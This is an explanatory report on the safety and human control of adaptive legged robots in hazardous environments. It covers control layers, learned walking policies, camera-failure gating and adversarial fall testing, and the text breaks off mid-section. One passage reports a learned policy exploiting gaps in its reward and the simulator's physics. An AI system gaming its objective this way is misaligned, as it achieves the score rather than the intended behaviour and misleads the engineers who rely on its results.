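# Safety and human control of adaptive robots in hazardous environments

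## What an adaptive robot is, and where a person can control it

An adaptive robot chooses its movements from what it senses, so the same command produces different actions in different circumstances. The main example is the quadruped, a four-legged robot that newspapers usually call a robot dog. Plant operators, rescue teams, armies and police forces send quadrupeds into reactors, mines, collapsed buildings and battlefields, where people cannot safely go and radio links often fail. Software called the controller turns a command such as "walk forward" into motor movements many times a second. The controller fills in most of the movement, which lets the robot cope with rough ground but also makes its exact actions hard to predict.

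### A missing stair

Suppose two robots walk down the same staircase, which is missing a tread. One replays a fixed sequence of joint angles that an engineer worked out for the intact staircase. The other has a single instruction, to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second.

The replaying robot swings a front leg to the planned angle, but the foot doesn't reach the ground. The sequence doesn't depend on ground contact, so the motors move to the next angles on schedule, the body's weight shifts onto the unsupported leg, and the robot pitches forward. Its operator could have listed every joint angle for every instant of the descent, and an operator who also knew about the tread could have predicted the fall.

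Playback of this kind works when conditions match the plan. *Stop to Decide* (2026), a study of quadruped inspection without maps, traces stair climbing without sensor feedback to the RHex line of six-legged robots. Spot, a quadruped that the US company Boston Dynamics sells, performs dance routines by playback. The company's *Choreography in Autowalk* warns that a robot running a routine cannot react to its surroundings and will hit anything in its path, and the company's *Choreography service* restricts the routines to flat floors with good traction.

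On the other robot, the foot also drops past the height where the tread should be. But the joint sensors detect that the leg is still extending, the inertial sensor detects that the body is starting to tip, and within a few hundredths of a second the controller computes new targets for all four legs. The robot may reach further down, pull the leg back, step sideways, or drop onto the next tread and catch itself, or it may fall. Its operator could have predicted the general direction and rough speed, but little about where the feet would go.

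The closest real test is in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023), where a quadruped stepped into a pit missing from its terrain map. After one missed step, the learned navigation software issued velocity commands to the right, got the robot out and resumed the walk to the target. Nobody had commanded the sideways steps. A conventional planner could not react, and the walking controller underneath it could not recover by itself. One pit is little evidence of how often such recoveries succeed.

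A robot can also damage itself while obeying a command. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022), a small quadruped without vision got down the test stairs in 100% of its trials, but it fell onto every step before steadying itself, and the impacts eventually detached its rear right hip.

### Three things called adaptation

Engineers use the word "adaptation" for three different processes, and each of them asks something different of whoever has to vouch for the robot.

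The simplest kind of adaptation is reacting to sensor feedback. The controller stays the same, but its outputs change when its inputs change, as in a thermostat. Many four-legged robots now use a neural network, called a policy, as their controller. Engineers train it by trial and error (reinforcement learning), usually in simulation. The policy produces one leg movement when the robot's body is level and another when it is tilted.

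A robot can go further by estimating hidden conditions. It uses its recent motion to infer something that no sensor measures directly, such as a slippery floor, an extra load or a damaged leg, and the policy takes that estimate as an additional input. The network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested this by abruptly cutting the joint ranges of a walking robot's front right leg to 30% of normal, and by adding a 5 kg load in mid-walk. The estimates settled in about 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds, and the robot changed its gait. The version without estimation typically lost its balance and fell, and the adapting robot also sometimes failed in the harshest settings. The estimates are in physical units so that a person can inspect them, which is useful for an investigation afterwards, but a supervisor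 cannot act on them within 0.4 seconds.

Changing the weights after deployment is a different matter, because the robot then runs a controller that nobody tested in that form. Several groups have done it on real machines:

- *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) bolted weight plates to two legs of a Unitree Go2, a small Chinese quadruped, and let the robot update its own policy on board for four minutes. It reports better tracking of commanded speeds, over five three-second trials per command.
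- *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) collected about 30 minutes of real movement data for each task, corrected a learned model of the robot's dynamics with it, and retrained the policy inside that model. The original policy failed all five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. The retrained one succeeded in 80% and 100% of them.
- *SHOES* (2026) fitted a robot with footwear and retrained only small add-on modules, leaving the original policy frozen. When the robot fell, training stopped until a person set it upright.

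The gains look real, but there have been few trials. The set-ups also depend on having time to practise and, in *SHOES*, on somebody standing nearby.

Spot reacts to feedback and does not retrain itself, but there is less evidence that it estimates conditions such as how slippery a floor is. Boston Dynamics' *starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* describes a production controller that combines a learned policy with model predictive control, which simulates the robot's next movements and picks the best. The company's engineers recreate falls in simulation, retrain the policy, run it on an internal fleet for thousands of hours and ship it in a software update. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) presents continuous estimation as a way to improve on policies trained only to tolerate variety. Boston Dynamics stresses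 training across random friction, stair sizes and roughness, and a policy trained this way can tolerate a slippery floor without estimating how slippery it is. It is safe to say that most deployed quadrupeds react, but only plausible that most also estimate, and makers publish too little for anyone to count.

The difference also matters for rules. In a draft robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) notes that a robot's control program is usually written before the robot is installed and that only the manufacturer can modify it afterwards. That description fits Spot's updates but not a robot that rewrites its own weights in a tunnel.

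### The layers of a robot, and how far an operator reaches

A legged robot makes its decisions in layers that run at different speeds. Frey and colleagues put motor control at roughly 200 to 1,000 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), locomotion at 50 to 200 Hz, and scene understanding, planning and navigation below 30 Hz. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), for example, a language model on a separate graphics processor directed a Go2.

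| Layer | Typical rate | Rate on the Go2 | What it settles | What an operator can do during a mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 200–1,000 Hz | 200 Hz | Current and torque at each joint | Cut the power |
| Locomotion | 50–200 Hz | 50 Hz | Foot placement, step timing, balance | Set the speed and direction it must follow |
| Navigation and planning | Below 30 Hz | 10 Hz | Route, obstacles, speed | Steer, choose goals, mark areas to avoid, stop |
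| Language model, where there is one | No standard rate | About 1 Hz | Order of subtasks | Give or change instructions |

A person needs around a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal. In that time, a 50 Hz policy issues ten sets of leg targets and a 200 Hz motor loop runs forty times. Even an attentive person can't react fast enough to intervene at those speeds, so during a mission a person can act only on the slow layers. The one exception is the power switch, which cuts power to the motors but doesn't let the person choose how they move.

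Spot's programming interface follows the same division. The commands in Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* include sit, stand, go to a position, move at a velocity, stop and power off, but none of them places a foot. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* requires a special licence for control of individual joints and advises developers to stream commands at 100 to 333 Hz, which is feasible for a program but too fast for a person using a joystick.

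"Human control" of such a robot therefore always means control of only some of its decisions. Engineers control the fast layers by designing and training them beforehand, but they are rarely the people operating the robot when it meets a missing stair. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), researchers replaced Spot's walking software with their own policy and reached more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the default controller's top speed. An operator who had taken the default top speed for a physical limit of the machine would have been relying on a software limit that other people could change.

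### What makes an environment hazardous

Hazards as physically different as radiation, gas, rubble and gunfire affect the control of a robot in similar ways. A hazardous environment here means one that keeps people out, degrades sensors, cuts communications and makes the robot hard to retrieve, though not every site does all of these.

The reason to send a robot into a hazardous environment is to keep people out. In the 2000s, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research site, argued for robots on the grounds that protective clothing slowed workers and that, where exposure limits applied, they could work for only several minutes at a time. Keeping people out also removes the most obvious danger the robot itself poses to them. Boston Dynamics' *spot user guide r2.0 va* tells people to keep at least two metres away, because Spot may move unpredictably or fall, and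 to use it only where a fall or collision poses no unacceptable risk. A sealed reactor hall easily meets those conditions, but a collapsed building with survivors or a flat with an armed man and a hostage does not.

Dust, smoke and darkness interfere with exteroception, the sensing of the surroundings by cameras and laser scanners, but not with proprioception, the sensing of the robot's own joint angles and tilt. *Stop to Decide* describes walking by proprioception alone as mature on mud, snow, rubble and stairs, but notes that this work leaves route-following to a higher layer that needs vision or laser scanning. A robot that cannot see may therefore stay upright but be unable to follow its route. Cameras can miss obstacles even in clean air. Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* warns that Spot's five depth cameras leave gaps, especially at the rear corners, even though the images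 on the operator's screen may overlap. Spot may also miss thin wires and glass walls. Boston Dynamics' *Hazard Avoidance* lets users mark such places for the robot to avoid, but states that the feature is not a safety system.

Lost communication is the main reason decisions shift from people to software. Frey and colleagues observe that rock blocks high-bandwidth radio underground, that an enemy can jam it in combat, and that cables have limited range. They conclude that legged robots in these settings need advanced autonomy "without human-in-the-loop control". This is true for decisions that cannot wait, such as how to cross a gap, but people can still control some other decisions, because a robot can follow limits that a person set before the link failed, or turn back until the link returns.

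In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a computer off the Spot robot must keep checking in, and the robot cuts motor power when a check-in comes too late. If the computer checks in by radio, losing the signal in a tunnel can have the same effect as a deliberate stop. The operator can lengthen the timeout, to as much as 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours) for the check-in that the firmware verifies. Since release 3.3, the operator can also run Spot without the service. Either choice keeps the robot moving when it loses the signal, but weakens the protection if something goes wrong there.

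A robot that falls in a laboratory is easy to retrieve, but in a contaminated corridor a fall may end the mission and leave the robot in the way of the next machine.

### Why legs, and what balance costs

Legs let a robot step over obstacles and climb stairs in buildings designed for people, while taking up little floor space. Frey and colleagues also compare legged robots with drones, which fly for short periods and struggle to handle objects in the air. Commercial walking-only quadrupeds run for 90 minutes to 6 hours on a battery and cover 4 to 20 km.

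The drawback of legs is that the robot has to balance. Early walking machines relied on static stability, which meant always keeping their centre of mass above the support polygon, the area outlined by the feet on the ground. Such a robot can freeze at any point in its stride and stay up. From the work of the American engineer Marc Raibert onwards, the field moved towards dynamic stability, in which continuous active control keeps the robot upright. A trotting quadruped often has only two diagonal feet on the ground, so its support polygon shrinks to little more than a line, and its next step has to stop it from falling. It cannot simply freeze in mid-stride, and it drops if someone cuts its motor power. Falls are rare in ordinary work according to Boston Dynamics, which claimed an average of hundreds of hours between them even before it added the learned policy.

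### From teleoperation to full autonomy

The current vocabulary, ISO (2021), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Autonomy comes in degrees. In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In full autonomy, it completes the mission without human intervention. A person is "in the loop" when an action cannot happen without their approval, and "on the loop" when they can only stop or correct it.

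These labels describe single decisions better than whole robots. An operator who steers a quadruped with a joystick is teleoperating its direction, while its footing is fully autonomous. A footstep can't wait for a person's answer, but a person can be in the loop for decisions that can wait, such as opening a door or entering a room.

In the draft ISO vocabulary's semi-autonomous mode, manual input may override the program, as in steering, or the program may override manual input, as in collision avoidance. The division of control can also change during a mission. INL was developing robots that adjusted their own level of autonomy as they worked, partly to cope with interrupted communication links. An operator may therefore have to work out which decisions the robot is making when the least information is available.

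### What the evidence has to answer

The safety and control of these robots depend on whether they behave as intended in conditions their training did not include, whether someone can stop them safely, and whether a person can notice trouble in time. The broken hip on the stairs is a reason to examine how a robot succeeds as well as how often. Frey and colleagues call the verification and certification of legged-robot controllers an open problem, with a substantial gap between what the machines can do and what anyone can formally guarantee. Stopping a robot safely can be difficult because it needs active control to stay upright and the stop signal may have to travel over a failing link. Noticing trouble in time can be difficult because the cameras have blind corners and the software adjusts in less than half a second.

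Responsibility for harm could fall on several parties. The maker trains the walking policy and can replace it in an update, a customer chooses the mission, and a licensed developer may have rewritten the gait. ISO's 2021 vocabulary defines the operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the intended operation. The draft that will replace it, which ISO has put to its members, adds changing parameters and programs to the operator's role, but leaves changes to the underlying control program to the manufacturer.

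## How a walking robot adapts to the ground, and how it performs in tests

Engineers settle how a walking robot will make its fast decisions before they deploy it. With a learned controller, they do this indirectly, by choosing the simulated ground, the scoring rule and the range of physical conditions. A learning algorithm then produces the policy that decides, for example, where to place a foot on a loose slab. The simulator's setup is therefore a useful starting point for judging how the robot will behave in a tunnel.

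*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly all the settings for its controller, also called PROOF, so this section uses that controller as the worked example. The controller runs on a Unitree Go2 with a single forward-facing depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

### Training in a simulator

Training starts with 4,096 copies of the robot, each on its own patch of simulated ground. The policy sets new joint targets 50 times a second. At first the targets are close to random and the robots fall. After every 24 steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. Wang and colleagues repeat this 8,000 times for the first of their two networks, which in total is equivalent to one robot walking for about half a year. Training both networks takes about four and a half hours on one consumer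 graphics card.

The ground includes slopes, rough floors, stairs with steps of 2 to 22 cm, platforms up to 70 cm high, narrow beams, and gaps up to 80 cm wide. Each type has ten levels of difficulty. A robot that crosses its patch moves up a level, and one that makes too little progress moves down. The policy struggled to learn a proper trot when it trained on the obstacle course from the start, so the first 1,500 rounds use only ordinary terrain.

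Someone has to think of each kind of ground to simulate. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025), for example, includes an oily floor and stepping stones. *FCTS* (2026) argues that this choice of terrain, rather than the policy, now limits performance. It proposes having a language model write new terrain based on a record of where and how the robot last failed. This widens the range of terrain considerably, but it only covers failures that the simulator can produce.

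The reward is a score computed at every step, and in PROOF it is a weighted sum of 20 terms. The positive term with the largest weight rewards matching the commanded velocity. It equals exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. A perfect match scores 1, while a robot that stands still when the command is 0.5 metres per second scores exp(−1), or about 0.37. Other terms reward staying upright and penalise high torque, jerky motion, stubbed feet, and contact by any part of the robot other than its feet.

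Details of the reward affect behaviour that an operator may take for granted. A robot needs a run-up before it jumps, so on obstacle terrain Wang and colleagues limit the penalty for going too fast. By their formula, exceeding the commanded forward speed reduces the velocity term by at most about 4%, however large the excess. A robot commanded to walk at 0.5 metres per second may therefore go faster when there is a gap ahead. The reward also doesn't depend on what kind of object the robot steps on, so a hose or a hand on the floor would count only as part of the terrain's shape.

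A learning algorithm will also exploit gaps in its scoring rule. When *LoComposition* (2026) removed the operating limits from training, the policy still made progress over the terrain, but by exploiting the simulator's physics with motions outside the limits the real robot needs.

### Varying the physics

The difference between the simulator and the world is called the sim-to-real gap. Wang and colleagues encountered it when they trained policies for the Go2 using the robot's reported maximum joint torque of 45 newton-metres. These policies transferred badly to the real robot in aggressive movements. Lowering the simulated limit to 30 newton-metres improved the transfer substantially.

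Frey and colleagues credit two techniques with closing most of the gap. One is to measure the real motors and fit the simulated motors to those measurements. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (Rytz, Ly and Havoutis, 2026) does this with motor models learned from recordings of two generations of ANYmal, a Swiss quadruped that weighs about 50 kg.

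The other technique is domain randomisation, which gives the simulated robots different physical properties and disturbances. PROOF's main ranges are these:

| Condition | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient under the feet | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Mass of the body | 0.5 kg lighter to 1 kg heavier |
| Mass of the other parts | 80% to 120% of nominal |
| Centre of mass of the body | Up to 5 cm off on each axis |
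| Motor stiffness and damping | 80% to 120% of nominal |
| Delay before the motors respond | 0 to 15 milliseconds |
| Push | Every 10 seconds, up to 0.5 metres per second on each axis |

A policy scores well under these conditions only if it walks acceptably in all of them. The real robot is then one more variant, if its friction, mass and delays fall within the ranges. The 15 kg load that made a policy fail in *Beyond Domain Randomization* would be far outside the ranges in this table.

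Frey and colleagues describe the result of training across wide ranges of conditions as an average solution, not tailored to the particular robot or its surroundings. A policy that has to stay upright at a friction coefficient of 0.2 will probably walk more cautiously than necessary on dry concrete.

### A teacher with the true terrain, a student with a camera

A simulator has exact data on the shape of the ground, which a real robot never has. Engineers use this data by training two networks, first a teacher and then a student. In PROOF, the teacher receives the robot's joint and tilt readings and 162 ground heights from the simulator. The heights cover a patch 1.7 metres long and 0.8 metres wide, with only slight noise added. The student receives the same joint and tilt readings, but instead of the heights it gets two slightly delayed depth images of 44 by 23 pixels.

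The student learns by imitation. It steers the simulated robots, and at each step the teacher computes what it would have done in the same situation. The algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to bring its actions closer to the teacher's. The student does the steering because its early mistakes take the robot into awkward positions that a competent teacher would rarely reach, and it needs examples of how to get out of them. Learning to walk from images by trial and error alone would be much harder, since the standard algorithm for that needs a great many attempts to find anything that works.

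Rytz and colleagues tested how much terrain information the deployed policy should receive. They compared a blind policy, a policy that receives a height map, and a compromise in which only the critic receives the map. The critic is a second network that estimates future reward and is used only in training. The compromise followed commands more consistently than the blind policy and was steadier than the policy with the map when the terrain data was noisy. This suggests that adding sensors can make a robot less stable when those sensors give bad data.

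### Estimating what no sensor measures

*Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2021), by Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik, is an early and much-cited method for estimating hidden conditions such as friction and load. During initial training, the policy receives a short numerical code that summarises the true values of these conditions. A second network then learns to reproduce that code from the robot's recent movements, and it supplies the code on the real robot. Recent movements are informative because a leg that moves less than commanded is carrying something, stuck in something, or damaged.

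Wang and colleagues point out that such methods react only after a change in the ground has affected the robot's contacts or body motion, which is too late for an obstacle that requires preparation.

Later systems often estimate quantities that a person can name. The estimator of Rytz and colleagues takes six recent snapshots of the robot's state and outputs the robot's velocity, the masses of its parts, its centre of mass and its leg dimensions. PROOF also has to estimate velocity, because the Go2 doesn't measure it directly. When the robot is told to walk at 0.5 metres per second, it therefore compares that command with an estimate of its speed.

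*ADAPT* (2026) estimated outside forces on a humanoid robot and passed the estimate to its control policy. Training covered forces up to 40 newtons, and the tests went up to 60. The policy followed commanded movements more closely than an otherwise identical policy without the estimate, including at forces above the training range. This is decent evidence that estimating forces helps somewhat beyond the training conditions, though 60 newtons is only modestly outside them.

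### Planning from a physical model

The main alternative to a learned policy is model predictive control (MPC), which uses an explicit physical model of the robot. At each step, the controller uses the robot's current state to compute which forces at the feet would keep the body on course over a short period ahead. It applies the beginning of that plan, then computes a new one. Each plan must also satisfy constraints written into the controller, such as a limit on how hard a foot can push sideways without slipping.

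*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the MIT Cheetah 3, a quadruped from 2018, as a representative case. Its controller used a simplified model of the body and a fixed schedule of which feet would be on the ground when. These simplifications made the calculation fast enough to run while the robot moved, but they also limit what the controller can handle, since a foot that misses the ground breaks the schedule. Frey and colleagues see this as the general weakness of MPC, because the model must be simple enough to compute in real time, and simple models handle messy contact poorly. Faster methods are making more detailed models practical. In 2025, researchers ran the South Korean quadruped KAIST HOUND on a full-body model with no fixed contact schedule.

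MPC and learned policies differ in what someone vouching for the robot can inspect. With MPC, an engineer can read the model, the constraints and the planned forces. After a fall, an investigator can compare the plan with the sensor log and find the assumption that failed. A learned policy is a set of weights, usually fewer than ten million, which a reader can't interpret individually. The reader can inspect the training recipe instead, including the terrain list, the reward and the randomisation ranges. The recipe can show whether the robot was trained on anything like the staircase where it fell, but it seldom explains why the robot placed its foot where it did.

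Some groups combine learned and model-based control to keep part of the legibility. In *CADENCE* (2026), the learned part chooses from 65 options, which are pairs of a leg and a candidate foothold, plus the option of taking no step. A model-based controller then carries out the choice. A log of those choices would be readable. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) let a learned policy adjust the gait and footholds of a model-based controller that could already trot by itself. Across a grid of simulated disturbances, the combination stayed up in 77% of cases on average, against 50% for the model-based controller alone. Of the policy's adjustments, foothold placement added the most to survival. The result comes from simulation, but it suggests that engineers can get much of the benefit of learning while keeping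 the readable layer.

### Walking on when the camera fails

A student policy that works well depends on its camera. When smoke, glare or mud ruins the image, the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. The policy still turns the image into terrain features, and the legs respond to ground that isn't there. PROOF deals with this in three steps.

The first is to teach the teacher to walk blind. On ordinary terrain (rough ground, slopes and stairs), the simulator blanks out the teacher's height information in 40% of cases, so the teacher learns one way of walking that uses terrain heights and another that relies on joint and tilt readings alone. While the student trains, the simulator corrupts the student's depth images in bursts of 0.1 to 5 seconds by blocking the whole frame, adding random noise or pasting in false rectangles. During each burst it also blanks out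 the teacher's height information, so the student learns to copy the teacher's blind walking when its own camera is useless.

PROOF also trains the student to estimate how reliable its reading of the terrain is. For each terrain feature, the student outputs a best guess and a variance, σ². If the guess is wrong by e, the training penalty is ½(e²/σ² + log σ²). A larger variance shrinks the first term but increases the second, and the sum is lowest when σ² equals e². The student therefore minimizes its penalty by reporting high variance on the kinds of image where its guesses tend to be poor. Wang and colleagues call the variance a relative signal rather than a calibrated probability that the image is bad. For example, it rises while the robot is in mid-jump over a gap because the edge has left the camera's view, even though the image is clean.

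The last step is a gate. A small network combines the variance with the terrain guess and the body readings into a score between 0 and 1. The network's training labels are exact because the simulator records when it corrupts the image. When the score drops below 0.5, the gate closes and sets all terrain features to zero. It reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes in the score from repeatedly switching the robot between two ways of walking. The gate is always fully open or fully closed because the teacher trained only with the terrain features fully present or entirely absent.

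*SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to handling pushes. A learned monitor tracks how close the robot is to falling and switches it from a compliant walking policy to one trained for recovery.

Wang and colleagues compared PROOF with two reduced versions in simulation, under strong visual corruption, with 100 episodes per method on each terrain. The figures are the percentage of successful crossings:

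| Terrain | No masked training | Masked training, no gate | PROOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Uphill | 0 | 79 | 99 |
| Downhill | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Stairs, climbing | 0 | 73 | 95 |
| Stairs, descending | 0 | 91 | 100 |

The column of zeros shows the effect of removing masked training. The teacher then has no blind way of walking for the student to copy, so detecting a bad image does not help. This version fails even on rough flat ground, which blind quadrupeds have crossed for years, so it fails because it depends on the camera, not because the terrain is too difficult.

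The rise from 73% to 95% on the stairs shows what the gate adds when the robot already has a blind way of walking. Each rate comes from 100 episodes, so sampling error gives ranges of roughly 64 to 81% and 89 to 98%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the version without the gate also lacks the variance estimate and the penalty that trains it, so the experiment can't show whether a gate without a variance estimate would have done as well.

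The comparison doesn't include a blind policy, one that never had a camera. PROOF walks more or less blind when its camera image is heavily corrupted, so a blind policy might match its 95%. PROOF would still have the advantage of using its camera when the image is good, which is useful but is a different claim. The difficulty of the stairs is also unclear. According to the main text, the tests use the middle level, but according to the appendix, robots start at the easiest level and move up as they succeed.

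The corruptions in these tests were stronger forms of the three used in training. Wang and colleagues separately tested the gate on two new kinds, stripes and ellipses that imitate reflections. The gate failed to close in 3% of steps with familiar corruption and 24% of steps with the new kinds. The deployed rule may do somewhat better, because it holds a closed gate shut until 0.8, while this test used a plain threshold of 0.5. But *PROOF*'s claim that the gate rejects unseen corruptions is too generous when it misses about a quarter of them. False alarms were rare throughout, at 0.4% or less, so the gate is more likely to trust a bad image than to reject a good one.

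### Why a blind robot cannot cross a gap

None of the five terrains in the table contains a gap. A robot can climb stairs without vision because it can detect each step by touch. It stumbles when its foot hits the riser, but its joints register the resistance, and the policy lifts the leg higher on the next attempt so the robot can continue.

A robot that relies on touch can't detect a gap in time to jump it. To clear 60 cm, the robot has to build up speed, choose a take-off point and push off before any foot passes the edge, but touch only detects the gap once a leg is already in it. One policy in *LoComposition*, trained to save energy and without any terrain sensing, held a front leg out and prodded the ground ahead. Prodding can find the edge of a gap but can't measure its width.

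Wang and colleagues accept this limit and do not mask the teacher or corrupt the student's images on gaps, platforms and beams. The gate changes only the walking policy's terrain input, not the commanded velocity. If dust blocks the camera's view two metres before a trench, the robot will therefore stay well balanced and continue towards the trench. The sensible response is to stop or slow down, but the navigation layer or an operator has to make that decision, and either would need a signal that the gate has closed.

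### The same controller on a real robot

The hardware tests used a Go2 on flat ground and on stairs with 15 cm risers. Operators covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it or waved a mirror in front of it, and software added blur, noise or blank frames. Each of the six corruptions had five trials on each surface at each commanded speed (0, 0.5 and 1 metre per second), for a total of 180.

The robot failed in seven of the trials, all while moving on the stairs. That is the condition that matters most, and the robot succeeded in about 88% of its 60 trials. Motion blur was applied in ten of those 60 and caused five of the seven failures. The blur mixes each depth image with earlier ones, which probably leaves an image that still resembles a staircase but in the wrong place. It wasn't among the three corruptions used to train the gate. A blacked-out camera caused no failures, although it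 looks far more alarming to a person.

With only five trials per cell, a robot that succeeds every time could still have a true failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The pattern across cells is more informative than any single cell.

Wang and colleagues also ran the robot over gaps and onto platforms indoors, with a clean camera and ten trials per setting. A trial counted only if the robot finished without a fall, an emergency stop or human help. PROOF did better than the reduced versions on the widest gap and was competitive with them on moderate ones. These trials show that the blind fallback didn't make the robot less agile. No test combined gaps with corrupted camera input, so the dusty trench remains untested.

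### Searching for a fall

People chose the disturbances in all of these experiments. A second learning algorithm can instead search for conditions that make the robot fall. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) notes that researchers have done this extensively for self-driving cars but seldom for walking robots.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary, a policy rewarded for making a walking robot fall. It receives the same observations as the walking policy, and every 0.02 seconds it can alter the velocity command, add an error to the robot's tilt reading, or apply a force to the robot. The researchers limited all three to ranges based on field experience, and penalised jerky attacks so that the errors would resemble real ones.

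The researchers first attacked a basic blind policy with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard push tests, including one that always used the maximum force, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. One hundred volunteers with a robotics background each had five minutes to bring the robot down using a joystick, and only three succeeded. The quickest took 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a comparable adversary.

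More seriously, the adversary defeated a policy that had been used in a winning entry to an underground robotics competition and rarely failed in the field. In simulation on flat ground, the adversary made the robot fall with velocity commands of at most half a metre per second and tilt errors of at most 3 degrees. The same attack worked on a real ANYmal, which the experimenters stopped before it hit the floor. When tilt errors were limited to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

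A tilt error of three degrees is realistic, since Shi and colleagues found errors of almost that size when they compared the robot's tilt estimate with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor. In their simulations, the robot stayed upright when subjected to only bad commands, only tilt errors or only small forces on its feet, but any two of these together made it fall. Testing one disturbance at a time would therefore have missed these failures.

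This does not mean that the robot is likely to fall on flat ground. The adversary shows how small a disturbance can make the robot fall, not how often one occurs. Real sensor errors aren't timed to the worst moment in the robot's stride, which is consistent with the policy's good field record. Controllers with a readable model can also fail this way. Shi and colleagues used the same method to make a simulated Unitree A1 fall while running an open-source MPC controller.

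### What retraining repairs

Shi and colleagues then retrained the field-tested policy, with the adversary replacing random disturbances in 5% of cases. New adversaries could not topple the robot running the retrained policy, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, either in simulation or in the real world. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy but stayed upright with the retrained one. The average error in following commands changed by less than a hundredth of a metre per second, so the retraining barely affected ordinary walking.

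In another experiment, however, retraining fixed only the weakness that the search had found. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could push the basic policy towards one side only, retrained the policy against it, and then let a new adversary push towards either side. The new adversary succeeded, mostly by pushing towards the side that the retraining had left out. Further rounds of attack and retraining helped in a similar test, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding every weakness. They also did not let the adversary alter the 208 terrain heights that the field-tested policy receives, because an attack on so many inputs is harder to learn.

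The search is still useful after ordinary domain randomisation. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood larger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still defeated it. Random pushes seldom form a damaging sequence.

Later work extends the method to other inputs and robots. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the closest successor on quadrupeds. Its adversary also learns which sensor readings to disturb. The experiments used simulated ANYmal and Unitree Aliengo robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) tested attacks on a Unitree G1 humanoid that also disturbed terrain data, which Shi and colleagues had not disturbed. The adversary also received simulator data that a real robot would not have, and the walking policy then trained against its attacks.

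*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot trained without adversarial disturbances succeeded in only 12% of trials when its speed command varied strongly and randomly around 0.5 metres per second. Adversarial training raised the success rate considerably. An operator's unsteady hand on the joystick or a poor radio link might cause similar variation.

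### Disturbances on the list and off it

A robot's risk of falling on a mission depends on how likely it is to meet each condition and how likely it is to fall when it does. Multiplying these two probabilities for each condition and adding the results gives the overall risk. Laboratory tests measure the chance of falling, one listed condition at a time.

*SafeMind* (2026) tested a quadruped controller with a built-in safety filter under 50-newton pushes, a sudden loss of grip, a 300-millisecond loss of perception, and abrupt 10 cm changes in ground height. The controller had no failures in 200 episodes of each test, while the controllers it was compared with failed in 3 to 8%. With no failures in 200 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or one fall in about 67 pushes. That would be excellent for a robot that is pushed hard once a month, but it may not be good enough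 for one that works all day among falling debris.

Many tests are less strict than that. *GPO* (2026) reports that a Go2 recovered from thrown basketballs, a dropped 5 kg dumbbell and slippery or muddy slopes, none of which had appeared in its training. Such demonstrations make it more plausible that a policy can cope with surprises in general. But people still chose these surprises, and they tend to choose ones they can stage in a laboratory or on the grass outside.

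The chance of meeting each condition has to be estimated from the places where robots work. For conditions that nobody has listed, both numbers are missing, and more trials of the listed conditions don't supply them. An adversarial search helps by trying combinations that no person would think of, but only within ranges that somebody set, such as tilt errors up to 3 degrees or forces on the feet up to 15 newtons.

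Most lists of conditions leave out moving ground. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* that most models, state estimators and controllers for legged robots are designed on the assumption that the ground stays still. On a ship in mild seas, Spot drifts noticeably out of position even when it is only stepping in place. The Vision 60, a quadruped from the US company Ghost Robotics, and the humanoid Digit also lose stability and follow commands less accurately on a moving platform. A deck can tilt by ten degrees or more over a wave period of eight to ten seconds, so the disturbance is continuous. PROOF's training, by contrast, uses a brief push every ten seconds on a floor that doesn't move. Thousands of successful push tests on a laboratory floor would not have revealed the problem, which matters because ships and offshore platforms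 are among the places where operators most want inspection robots.

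## What can be proved about safe movement and safe stopping

Tests show how a robot behaved in the conditions tested. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test, as long as the robot and the floor behave as the equations assume. Engineers rarely prove anything about a learned policy itself. They usually add a smaller piece of software and prove something about that. The most common addition is a safety filter, which checks each proposed command and changes any that would lead to a forbidden state.

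### A robot approaching an edge

Suppose a robot is walking towards the edge of a loading platform. It is d metres from the edge, moves at v metres per second, and can brake at a metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so its distance to spare is

h = d − v²/(2a)

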